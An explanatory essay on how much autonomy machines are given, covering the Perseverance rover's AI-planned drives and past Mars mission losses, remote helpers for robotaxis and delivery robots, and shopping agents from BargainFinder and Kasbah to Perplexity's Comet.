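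Even letting the rover rearrange its own timetable took years. Until October 2023, the ground team fixed the time of each activity, so if one finished early, the rover could sit idle until the next was due. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) describes the planning software that now adjusts the schedule to actual conditions. Its developers began work in 2016 and started formal testing in October 2021, two years before the rover used it, according to a presentation from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2025), which builds and operates the rovers for NASA.

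The longest drives still depend on people, partly because the rover's estimate of its position gets worse as it travels. If the error grows too large, the rover can no longer reliably locate the keep-out zones. People normally correct the estimate by matching the rover's pictures to a map made from orbit, which takes a full exchange of messages with Mars. In February 2026 Perseverance did the matching itself for the first time, at the end of a 159-metre drive.

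The rover calculated its position on a processor with faulty memory, so the engineers required two runs to agree, normally to within 10 centimetres, before it could accept a new position. The first attempt failed and the next two gave identical answers. This automatic check replaces a human one and should eventually let the team send the rover a kilometre or more on a single plan. It wouldn't catch a mistake that both runs shared, such as an error in the map.

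### The drives of December 2025

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance followed routes that Anthropic's Claude language models had drafted. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) gives the distances as 210 and 246 metres. Anthropic gives the path as about 400 metres.

JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed high-resolution orbital images and slope data from elevation models to identify bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and other features. It laid out a path in ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which human planners also use.

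The engineers ran these commands through a virtual replica of the rover and checked over 500,000 *telemetry variables*, values a rover sends back about itself, such as its position. JPL describes the replica as virtual, although ScienceAlert identifies it as the full-size test rover in JPL's yard.

The engineers also changed the route. Pictures from the rover's cameras gave them a clearer view of sand ripples on either side of a narrow corridor, and they divided the path there more finely than Claude had. Anthropic says Claude had not seen those pictures, although JPL said in its announcement that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners. Anthropic calls the changes minor, and they may have been, but they show that the engineers did more than approve the plan. Unlike most people who approve an AI agent's requests, they had time, expertise and evidence that the model lacked.

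Once the rover set off, AutoNav steered it between the waypoints, without Claude or the engineers taking part. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the many paths the rover evaluated from moment to moment on 10 December. JPL's map of that day's drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

ScienceAlert's report that Perseverance travelled the 456 metres "without human control" is true of the driving, as it would be for any drive the rover makes, but not of the planning. People decided to hold the demonstration, supplied the data, tested the commands, altered the route and sent it to Mars. JPL's claim that the AI created a route "without the input of human route planners" fits Claude's first draft better than the version the rover received.

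Claude did a planning job that only people had done before, but it had less delegated autonomy than AutoNav, a much older kind of program. People had to examine everything Claude wrote before any of it could move a wheel, a strict form of prior approval. AutoNav steered for hours while nobody could intervene.

How much time the method saves is uncertain. Anthropic reports that the engineers estimate it will halve the time they spend planning routes, but the estimate rests on very few drives, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. A fair test would have people and Claude plan routes over the same ground and compare the planning time, the number of corrections and how the routes perform in simulation.

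The saving would be welcome, since 25 people left the operations team in little over a year and the team could replace only 40% of them because of budget cuts. But a smaller team that sees good routes from Claude week after week might review them less carefully, as people tend to do with reliable machines.

As of late October 2026, NASA does not seem to have announced another AI-planned drive. Verma (2026), in *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World*, reports the rover's new distance record and still describes the use of generative AI to guide AutoNav as something the team is exploring.

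### A stuck rover and a lost orbiter

In spring 2009 Spirit's wheels broke through a thin crust and sank into soft sand. NASA spent months using a duplicate rover in a sandbox on Earth to test ways to free it, but the attempts on Mars failed, and in January 2010 the agency gave up on driving it again. Spirit could no longer turn its solar panels towards the low winter sun, and it stopped transmitting that March.

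A better map does not necessarily keep a rover out of trouble, because AutoNav judges ground mainly by its shape. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that shape alone doesn't reveal how much the wheels will slip or how soft the soil is. People can make the same mistake. In autumn 2024, Perseverance's planners expected an easy climb up a hill called Summerland Trail because the slope was moderate and the surface looked harmless. But the surface was so loose that the rover repeatedly exceeded its slip limits and stopped. The planners eventually got it up the hill by heading for an area where rocks showed through, and partly by driving backwards and across the slope.

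The slip limits work even when nobody has foreseen the danger. Perseverance compares successive pictures during over 99% of its driving to measure how far it has moved. If its wheels have turned far enough to cover ten metres but it has moved only two, the software can end the drive before the rover digs itself in. The planners sometimes relax this protection. In late 2024 the rover reached ground so featureless that the comparisons kept failing, which halted its drives. For the next drive, the planners switched off the usual response to these failures and required one successful comparison every 20 metres. They knew from the design specifications that the rover could still free itself after turning its wheels that far without moving, and the ground had proved firm.

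NASA knew before Spirit got stuck that sand could trap a rover. In 2005 Opportunity had sunk into a ripple, and the team needed 39 sols to get it out. Spirit's case still looks like a responsibility gap, since it is hard to name anyone who could have known about that patch of sand. But by Johnson and Noorman's argument, the people who kept Spirit driving were responsible for taking a known kind of risk, even if none of them deserved blame for the particular place where it got stuck. They had good reason to take that risk, because Spirit was in the sixth year of a mission planned for about 90 days and could explore very little without driving.

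In June 2006, the controllers of Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA spacecraft that had been orbiting Mars since 1997, made a mistake. They sent an update to correct a mismatch in the settings stored on board, but it went to the wrong place in the computer's memory and damaged two unrelated settings. One limited how far a solar panel could turn, and the other controlled where the antenna would point in an emergency.

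Nothing obvious happened for five months. Then on 2 November the controllers ordered a routine adjustment of the solar panels. The spacecraft sent back a series of alarms and signalled that it had stabilised, and then the controllers lost contact with it for good. NASA's internal review board reported the probable sequence in April 2007. The spacecraft had turned to an angle that exposed a battery to direct sunlight, the battery overheated, and eventually both batteries ran down. Because of the damaged antenna setting, the spacecraft couldn't send information about the problem to Earth.

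Checking more often, as the warehouse model in the previous section would suggest, probably wouldn't have helped. The controllers were in regular contact with the orbiter throughout those five months, but the damaged settings had no visible effect until the spacecraft needed them, so ordinary status reports were very unlikely to expose the error. The team could best have caught it before sending the update, or just afterwards by comparing the spacecraft's memory with what they had meant to write.

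The board found that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures were inadequate. It proposed reviewing unusual changes to stored data more closely before transmitting them, and checking whether a spacecraft's emergency mode could make it overheat.

### Why nobody sues

When Spirit got stuck, NASA had set the rover's task, owned it and lost the use of it. No customer needed a refund and no bystander was hurt. In the warehouse model, NASA's share of the harm was close to 1, so it had good reason to take care even without the threat of damages. NASA did not act entirely alone, because the California Institute of Technology manages JPL under contract and employs many of the people who write the commands. But the agency and the contractor want much the same thing from a rover, and they can settle by contract what they owe each other.

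Without lawsuits, accountability works mostly through reviews, many of them held before anything goes wrong. When JPL wants to install new software on Perseverance, each group tests its part, and each approver then says at a formal meeting whether they accept it. In 2025 the group responsible for driving could not finish its tests in time because engineers had taken motors out of the test rover for another experiment. The mission team installed the software but kept the untested driving features switched off.

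Reviews also settle who is accepting which risk. In March 2025 the scientists wanted to grind a clean patch on a rock named Great Mountain. The engineers noted that its surface was rougher than their guidelines allowed. A slip would be unlikely to damage the drill but could take one or more sols to recover from, and the team accepted that risk. The drill slipped, and the scientists didn't get their patch. They had known the risk and they bore the lost time, so nobody could reasonably complain of having been misled.

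In a negligence case over the loss of Mars Global Surveyor, evidence that the controllers had followed established procedures might well have helped the defence. NASA's review board instead treated it as a reason to change the procedures. The board could be frank about this because there was no victim who could use its findings to claim compensation.

An agency that investigates itself may go easy on its managers, and neither the taxpayers who fund a lost spacecraft nor the outside scientists who were relying on its data have a claim against anyone. An internal review also wouldn't be enough if the machine had hurt someone who had no say in the risk. There are no people near Perseverance to injure, but a robotaxi that gets advice from a remote worker is usually surrounded by people who never agreed to take part.

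## Robots that ask distant workers for help

Driverless vehicles in the United States drive themselves and, unlike NASA's rovers, don't receive a day's orders in advance. When a vehicle's software can't interpret what is ahead, it sends a question to a worker who may be on another continent. In February 2026 Senator Markey sent 14 questions about these workers to seven companies, and their replies describe the work in some detail.

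The companies disagree about what the job resembles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the remote workers who help Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while a Waymo assistant responds to one car's request and moves on to another's.

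### One request, step by step

Suppose a Waymo car comes up behind a delivery van that has stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The software can't determine whether the van is about to move, so it sends a request for help. No worker watches a particular car, so the company's system assigns the request to someone in a common pool who is free and has the right certification.

The car stays in control of itself while it waits and keeps interpreting the scene. In its letter to the senator, Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before a worker answers. If the van is still in the way, the worker suggests a path around it. The software checks this path against what the car's sensors detect at that moment, and can reject it or wait. In a video Waymo published in 2024, a car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the car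 has moved on, the worker returns to the pool. Waymo says workers answer requests in "a matter of seconds" on average.

A request doesn't always mean that the car is stuck. Waymo's software sometimes sends one as a precaution when it could confidently carry on.

At Motional and May Mobility, the worker's role is closer to approving actions before the vehicle takes them. A Motional car that meets something unusual typically stops or slows right down, then sends the worker a plan. The worker approves it or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get past a crowded pick-up area. May Mobility's workers can approve choices outside the vehicle's pre-approved behaviour. In both cases, the software still decides whether it can carry out the plan safely.

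Some of Waymo's remote workers also do jobs that have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a car is empty or needs cleaning. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions, police and towing. In January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who had run into the road between stopped cars. She reported minor injuries. A remote worker called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the curb, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A remote worker could not have braked in time, and Waymo says it doesn't design its cars' requests for help as a way to avoid collisions.

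### What each company lets its workers do

The letters, with the follow-up answers that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected, show how much the arrangements differ.

| Company | Can a remote worker drive? | Where the workers are | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | No | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | No | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 |
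| Motional | No | Nevada | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | No | United States | 200 |
| Tesla | As a last resort, up to 10 mph | Texas, California | Not given |
| Waymo | No, apart from a 2 mph tool it has used only in training | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | Median 150 (US), 250 (abroad) |
| Zoox | No | United States | At worst 333 |

Aurora and May Mobility designed their systems so that remote workers have no access to the steering, brakes or accelerator. Aurora argues that this also prevents an intruder from using the remote link to drive a truck.

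Tesla's workers can move a car a short way forwards or backwards, change its destination or restart its systems. As a last resort they can take direct control, but only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less and its software grants access. (Tesla says elsewhere in its letter that the car must be stationary.) Tesla says this lets a worker quickly move a car out of a dangerous spot instead of leaving it there until somebody arrives. Aurora gives up this benefit in return for a system that is harder to misuse.

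Waymo says it has never used remote driving. But it has built a tool that a specially trained worker could use to slowly move a stopped car off a fast road and onto the shoulder, at fixed steering angles. Using this tool might well count as driving under the Law Commission's test, which treats anyone who steers or accelerates as a driver.

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks the companies draw the line between advising and driving in the wrong place. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that when a worker tells a car what colour a traffic light is, the worker is doing part of the driving. Waymo had told the Senate that such advice was just one additional input. Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer.

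The comparison with a pedal goes a little too far, because the software can reject a worker's advice. Koopman also suggests that a Waymo car awaiting help temporarily becomes a driver-assistance system, which needs a human to supervise it. But Waymo's workers can't supervise a car, because they see it only briefly and have no brake. He is still right on the broader point that safety depends on how well the car and the worker perform together, and calling the worker an adviser doesn't show how well they do.

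Shifts and breaks also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Workers who answer requests probably have less trouble with the fading attention Bainbridge described, since they aren't staring at a screen where nothing happens. A long shift could still tire them, and they may then answer a simple question too quickly.

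### Workers in the Philippines

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. None of the other six companies uses staff abroad. Waymo's workers in the Philippines must hold a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them in local road rules. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for passing an American driving test, and that signals take two-thirds longer to reach these workers than to reach Waymo's workers in the United States.

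Delay is a greater concern for remote driving than for remote assistance. A car at 35 mph travels about a metre and a half in the extra tenth of a second, which could matter to somebody steering it from Manila. The delay matters much less when the car is stopped and the worker needs several seconds to look at the picture and answer. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for assistance.

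But medians can hide the delays most likely to cause trouble. May Mobility's worst-case delay is several times its usual one, and Waymo's letter doesn't give a worst case. Waymo says that its workers report serious delays and that the car looks for a safe place to pull over if it can't keep a stable connection.

### Why 43 cars per worker says little

Waymo says in its blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), published alongside its letter, that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. This ratio resembles the fan-out that roboticists calculate, but it doesn't show that Waymo's cars hardly ever need help.

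The ratio can't support that conclusion, because it compares the number of workers with the number of cars and doesn't show how many questions the cars send. At any given moment, some of the 3,000 cars are charging or parked, and some of the 70 workers are dealing with a collision, checking for litter or waiting for work.

Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per worker is consistent with very different rates of requests for help. Its cars drive over four million miles a week, and the 70 workers on duty around the clock put in 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles. If each answer takes 30 seconds, workers who were busy all the time would answer a question for about every three miles driven, or three or four for every paid trip. If they were busy only 1% of the time, they would answer one for about every 280 miles, or one for every 28 paid trips.

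To tell these possibilities apart, one would need the figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey, which is how often the workers help. He also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan, and they withheld that too. Their reasons differ:

- Waymo calls the figures trade secrets that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors. It also says the raw number of requests isn't relevant to how well the software performs, since most requests resolve themselves.
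- May Mobility also claims confidentiality, and argues that its rate changes constantly and that companies don't measure it in the same way, so comparisons could mislead.
- Aurora says only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.
- Nuro says that the details requested could compromise security or privacy, or give away proprietary information.
- Tesla's letter skips the question, but it says that some answers would reveal trade secrets.
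- Motional and Zoox describe how their workers help without saying how often.

Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, compared with only about 6% by 2026. This suggests that the software learned to get around such obstacles, but it doesn't show that the cars need less help overall. The total number of requests could have stayed the same if other kinds increased.

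Markey objects that companies advertise their vehicles as autonomous while concealing how much people help them. The report singles out Tesla because its remote workers can drive the cars and its "Full Self-Driving" system, despite the name, needs constant human supervision.

Waymo is right that a raw count of requests could mislead. A car that requests help whenever its software is uncertain may be safer than one that proceeds without it, and if the public ranked companies by how rarely their cars request help, each company would have a reason to make its cars proceed without it more often. But this is a poor reason to withhold the second figure Markey requested, the share of sessions in which human input changes the vehicle's plan. Requests that the software resolves by itself wouldn't count toward that share, so publishing it would largely meet Waymo's objection.

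The worry about competitors is harder to dismiss, but it applies mainly to publishing the figures. Waymo said it would not put them in a letter without legal protection for them. A regulator could examine them in confidence and publish only what the public needs. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate, and he is preparing legislation, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*.

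### The school bus in Austin

The public record of the remote worker's wrong answer about the school bus in Austin is unusually detailed. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, the westbound bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. The street has no central divider, and the bus was displaying its stop signals, which require drivers to stop under Texas law.

An empty Waymo car heading east was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then overtook the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by on its right. A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it. Six vehicles, five of them with human drivers, passed the bus without a crash.

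The software was right to stop, and at first it did better than the people driving around it. It then acted on a wrong answer from a person, which suggests that human input doesn't always make a machine safer.

Markey's office asks whether the worker held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had supplied outdated pictures. Both explanations are less likely because the worker was in Michigan. Waymo's median delay for its American centres is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still with its signals on. The risks of employing assistants in the Philippines, whatever they are, don't explain this mistake.

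The NTSB hasn't yet explained it either. As of September 2026, its latest account was the preliminary report from March, which gives no probable cause. The report also leaves out what the worker could see, how long the worker looked, and how much weight the software gave its own evidence about the bus. A dark or badly framed picture would suggest an equipment problem, while a hurried answer to a clear picture would suggest a problem with training or workload. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear before 2027.

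### Can the software refuse bad advice?

All seven companies told Markey that their software would not follow unsafe advice. Markey's report says that the Austin incident casts doubt on this claim. It does, but the claim may still be true of some kinds of advice.

When a worker suggests a path, the software can compare it with what the sensors detect. If a cyclist is in the way, the car can wait. Waymo says in its letter that the software refuses unsafe path suggestions. In Austin, the worker supplied a fact instead. The software had asked for help because it couldn't determine whether the bus's signals were active, so it had little basis for detecting that the answer was wrong. The road past the bus may also have been clear, in which case a check for obstacles would not have detected the danger that a child might step out a moment later.

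So the software may be quite good at rejecting advice that would make the robot hit something it can detect, but much worse at rejecting a false answer to its own question. The companies don't distinguish between these two abilities in their assurances.

The two possible mistakes in Austin also had very different consequences. If the worker had wrongly answered "yes", an empty car would have waited a little longer. Waymo could require two workers to agree before a car passes a possible school bus, much as Perseverance needs two matching calculations before it accepts a new position. If each worker wrongly answered "no" once in 100 times, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would do so once in 10,000 times. But a bad picture could mislead both workers, so the improvement would probably be smaller. Waymo could also have the car stay put whenever its software detects that the stop arms might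 be out, regardless of the worker's answer.

Markey had asked each company to describe any crash, disengagement or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said there were none. Waymo replied five weeks after the Austin incident and declined to answer, calling the information confidential. The question may not have covered Austin, since nothing crashed and nobody has established that there was a near miss. Still, the public learned the remote worker's answer only because the NTSB published it two weeks after Waymo's reply.

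### A software fix that did not settle the matter

Waymo cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months before January, and the company had traced the earlier cases to a different cause. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car that had stopped for a school bus could then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and move out of the way.

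Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions. In January, by contrast, the car asked a person and acted on the answer, and correcting the earlier miscalculation wouldn't have prevented that.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports a further incident in Austin on 25 March 2026, while children were boarding. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

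NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. If several turn out to involve wrong answers from workers, the company would have to change the questions it asks them, the pictures it shows them or the number of people who must agree, as well as improve the software's own judgement.

### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights across the city went dark. The software in Waymo's cars treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But it sometimes sends a distant worker a request to confirm that crossing is safe, and the car waits for the answer.

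The cars coped for the first few hours. Around five in the afternoon, requests rose far above their usual level and the workers fell behind. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped abruptly with their hazard lights blinking, while others stood in the middle of junctions as traffic swerved around them. Waymo suspended its service.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals, though the company accepts part of the blame. In a passage that Stanford CIS quotes, Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and delayed some answers, which added to the congestion.

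A rough calculation suggests how much the timing of the requests mattered. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and each answer had taken 30 seconds, 70 workers, the number Waymo gave two months later, could have handled them in 50 minutes if the requests had arrived evenly. The actual capacity was lower, because those workers also served other cities and perhaps not all of them had the right certification. Waymo hasn't said how many requests there were.

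Stanford CIS points out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a junction could mean moving one particular car first. A system that handles each request separately may not help that car first. If a worker gives the third car in a line a correct answer, it still can't move until somebody helps the first.

The companies' usual safeguard is to have a car pull over if it loses contact. In San Francisco the workers were still there but answered slowly, and a car that waits in a junction may keep its passenger safe while it holds up a bus or an ambulance. Like the warehouse owner, Waymo bears only part of the harm from that delay.

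As the power cut went on, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It also announced a software update that would let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", Smart Cities Dive (2025) reported. The cars will presumably send fewer requests for help, which should shorten the queue, but the update also removes a human check that Waymo once considered worthwhile. The thousands of successful crossings are some evidence that the software can manage without this check, though nobody outside the company knows how many of them a worker had confirmed.

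Zoox describes another approach in its letter. It tracks how busy its workers are, and when they are overstretched it can transfer requests to another centre, bring in more staff or offer fewer robotaxis. The company loses fares when it takes cars off the road early, but much of the burden falls on everyone else in the street if the cars are left waiting for answers. Zoox hasn't had to show that this works in a blacked-out city with a fleet the size of Waymo's.

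### On the pavement and in the home

Delivery robots that move at walking pace use remote workers in similar ways. In 2019 the San Francisco Chronicle reported that workers in Colombia were guiding Kiwibot's food-delivery robots around Berkeley, California, by sending them new waypoints every five to ten seconds. Planners for the Mars rover Perseverance also send waypoints, but for a whole day's drive at once. The Kiwibots had far less delegated autonomy than a customer who saw one arrive alone might have assumed.

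These robots are too small and slow to do the damage a car can, but they have caused trouble. In September 2022 a Serve Robotics robot rolled through a police crime scene in Los Angeles after a bystander lifted the tape. The company said a remote operator had decided to go ahead, so the mistake was made by a human, as in Austin.

A robot that stops as a precaution can also put somebody in danger. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a University of Pittsburgh student who uses a wheelchair, described in CityLab how a Starship delivery robot had stopped on the ramp she needed to get off a busy road. She was stuck in the road as the traffic lights changed.

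Household robots can let remote workers see inside people's homes. In October 2025 the robotics company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid meant to do chores. If NEO hasn't learned a chore, its owner can book a session in which a 1X employee operates it remotely. Joanna Stern tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal that month and reported that a person was controlling it during every task she saw.

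In such a session the employee controls the robot's movements to do a chore the owner has chosen, which is much closer to remote driving than to remote assistance. The employee also has to see the room. 1X said that an operator could connect only with the owner's approval, and that owners could have people blurred and put parts of the home off limits. But the company also wants recordings from homes to train its software. An owner who approves a session to get the dishwasher loaded may also be supplying training data, and has no easy way to check who looks at it afterwards.

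A household robot has already exposed people in this way without anyone steering it. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner had taken intimate pictures inside homes, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot had sent the pictures to another company, Scale AI, whose contract workers in Venezuela labelled them to train software. Some workers posted the pictures in online groups. iRobot said the people in the homes had agreed to let the machines record them, but several later told the magazine they hadn't expected strangers to look at the pictures.

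## How shopping bots work and how much they decide

A robotaxi contacts a remote worker only when its software needs help. Throughout a task, the Assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser sends screenshots to a remote computer, where a language model determines what to click next. People have used simpler shopping software since 1995. At first it only looked up prices, but later programs negotiated prices, filled in order forms and, in one art project, chose what to buy.

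### Looking up prices

In 1995 Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, a program that compared CD prices. A user named an album, and the program looked up its price at several online music shops. BargainFinder left the buying decision to the user, but a third of the shops it consulted still blocked it. Moukas, Guttman and Maes explain in *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce* that the shops didn't want to compete on price alone. A shop that had paid for good reviews and helpful staff might charge a dollar more than its competitors, and BargainFinder's list showed only the price.

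A shop that is cheapest for some products gains customers from price comparison as well as losing them, which may be why many sellers of computer products cooperated with a similar program called uVision.

Shops could easily block BargainFinder because all its requests came from one central site. Jango, which the Seattle company Netbot released in a test version in 1997, avoided this by sending requests from each user's own browser, so they looked like visits from ordinary customers. Moukas and colleagues concluded that any shop with an online catalogue would have to deal with such programs whether it wanted to or not. Nearly thirty years later, Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns a similar technique.

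Jango also handled more of the shopping. According to the University of Washington's *Software robot uses UW technology to ease on-line shopping* (1997), a user typed in a product, or just a detail such as a book's author, and Jango identified relevant shops and review sites. It usually reported prices, reviews and specifications in less than a minute. If the user decided to buy, Jango filled in the order form with details the user had given at registration.

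The user still chose the product and the shop, but only from the shops Jango had consulted. A comparison program can therefore influence a purchase without choosing the product or the shop, because a user is unlikely to buy from a shop that isn't listed.

Early programs also had trouble reading the shops' pages. Doorenbos, Etzioni and Weld, in *A Scalable Comparison-Shopping Agent for the World-Wide Web*, complained that most of the Web was loosely structured text, with nothing to indicate its meaning to a program. A person can see that "$12.99" is the price and "1997" is the year of release, but a program needed rules for each shop's layout. Their program, ShopBot, learned these rules automatically from a shop's pages. Today's language models can usually read an unfamiliar page, so a shopping agent can use almost any shop without special preparation.

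### Haggling within limits

In 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab built Kasbah, an online marketplace where programs haggled with each other for their users. Chavez and Maes, in *Kasbah*, describe programs that used no AI techniques. A seller described an item and set a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The seller also chose how quickly the asking price would fall, from a linear, quadratic or cubic curve. A simple formula gives curves of this kind:

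asking price = desired price − (desired price − lowest price) × (time elapsed ÷ time allowed)ⁿ

Here *n* is 1 for the linear curve, 2 for the quadratic and 3 for the cubic. A buyer's program did the reverse, starting with a low offer and raising it towards the buyer's limit.

In a sale that Chavez and Maes recorded, one program was selling an ace of spades. Its asking price started at 100 units of play money and could fall to 50 over 226 seconds. Another program was set to buy any spade, and its offer could rise from 70 to 110 over 286 seconds. Both changed their prices at a constant rate, and they contacted each other about every 19 seconds.

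| Seconds elapsed | Seller's price | Buyer's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 70 |
| 20 | 96 | 73 |
| 40 | 91 | 76 |
| 59 | 87 | 78 |
| 77 | 83 | 81 |
| 96 | 79 | 83 (by the formula) |

At 96 seconds the seller's program offered the card at 79, and the buyer's program accepted. If the buyer's program had gone first, it would have offered 83, and the seller's program would have accepted. Kasbah ran the programs in random order, so chance determined which user gained the four-unit difference.

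The curve mattered more. With the cubic curve, which keeps the price high until late, the seller's price would have met the buyer's after about 136 seconds, at about 89. The seller would have earned more but risked losing the buyer to another spade seller.

In a test with playing cards, users were disappointed when their programs did things no person would do, such as accepting an offer when a better one was available. Many also didn't want to set prices and price curves. Chavez and Maes point out that people selling a house tell their estate agent it is taking too long and expect the agent to work out what to do, rather than specifying a price curve.

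Yet people also want to know what a program will do with their money. *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, by Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues, describes a larger trial that the Media Lab held in October 1996. The team simplified the programs beforehand because early tests suggested that people were uneasy about delegating sales to something complex and hard to predict. They concluded that users' trust, more than the technology, limited how clever such a program could be.

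Users of the original Kasbah could require their programs to get approval before closing a deal. In the trial, the programs closed deals themselves and then notified their owners by pager. The 171 participants each received three objects, such as a mug or a camera, and 50 units of play money. They created 625 programs in six hours, and 510 of these made deals.

Some participants bought more than they could pay for. A few had misunderstood how their programs haggled, others had expected to sell things sooner, and some assumed that overspending had no consequences. The design made this easy because each program had its own limit but no information about its owner's total budget. If someone with 50 units created three buying programs with limits of 40 each, the programs could commit that person to paying 120. Chavez and colleagues suggest a shared budget, or linking the programs so that when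 one buys something, the others stop.

The participants also kept intervening, changing or deleting a program 6.5 times on average, or about once an hour. At one point somebody spread a false rumour that everyone would get a free watch at the end of the day. People hurried to change the prices in their watch-buying programs, and the price of watches collapsed until somebody corrected the rumour. The programs followed their instructions throughout.

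Kasbah's programs chose whom to trade with, when and at what price, without anyone approving each deal. But they could buy only the kind of item the user had named, for no more than the user's limit, so a single mistake was unlikely to be serious. Firm limits set by the user make delegation safer, even if the machine acts alone.

### A program that bought drugs

In 2014 the Swiss artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who work as !Mediengruppe Bitnik, let a program choose the goods as well. Their *Random Darknet Shopper* had $100 in Bitcoin to spend each week. It picked an item at random from a market on the darknet, a part of the internet reachable only with special software, and had it sent to Switzerland, where the artists displayed the purchases at the Kunst Halle gallery in St. Gallen.

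Hackaday's *A Robot's Black Market Shopping Spree* lists a collection of *Lord of the Rings* audiobooks, a fake Hungarian passport, a stolen Visa card and some ecstasy. The artists said none of the sellers had cheated them.

Hackaday asked who would be liable if a robot bought drugs "on its own accord" and gave them to its owner. Several readers replied that anyone who makes a program buy random goods in a place that sells drugs should expect to receive drugs. This seems right. The program could buy from a huge range of products, but it didn't compare them. Weisskopf and Smoljo chose the market, the budget and the method of selection, so they could foresee what kind of thing would arrive, though not the particular item.

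In January 2015, a day after the exhibition ended, the St. Gallen public prosecutor seized the work. The artists said this was meant to keep the drugs from endangering anyone. In April the prosecutor returned everything except the ecstasy, which the authorities destroyed, and dropped the case against the artists. The prosecutor accepted that possessing the pills was a reasonable way to prompt a public debate, and the office told CNBC that the artists had not intended to sell or take them.

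The decision therefore depended on the artists' purpose, not on the program's independence. A person whose bot bought ecstasy for no artistic purpose might not be treated the same way.

### How Comet buys a kettle

Comet runs on the user's computer like any other browser. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out how its Assistant works, following the court's description. For a kettle, the process might go like this:

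1. The user types "buy me a kettle for under $40 on Amazon". The browser opens Amazon's site, where the user is already logged in.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. Software on the servers works out the next action, such as typing "kettle" into the search box, and sends back an instruction.
4. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the user's browser, which then loads the next page from Amazon.
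5. The Assistant sends another screenshot, and the cycle repeats until the kettle is in the basket and the browser has reached the checkout page.

Ropes & Gray, another law firm, stresses that only the user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, communicates with Amazon. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains that a browser of this kind can let the software act within the user's logged-in session without giving the language model the password. But the model usually runs on the provider's servers, so most of what the software reads on a page goes there.

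As with Jango, the shop sees what looks like an ordinary customer. Comet identifies itself to websites as Google Chrome, and Amazon complains that this makes the Assistant look like a human shopper. Educated Guesswork replies that browsers have long imitated one another because some websites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. This is a good reason for Comet to resemble Chrome when a person is using it, but it doesn't explain why a shop shouldn't be able to find out that software is doing the shopping.

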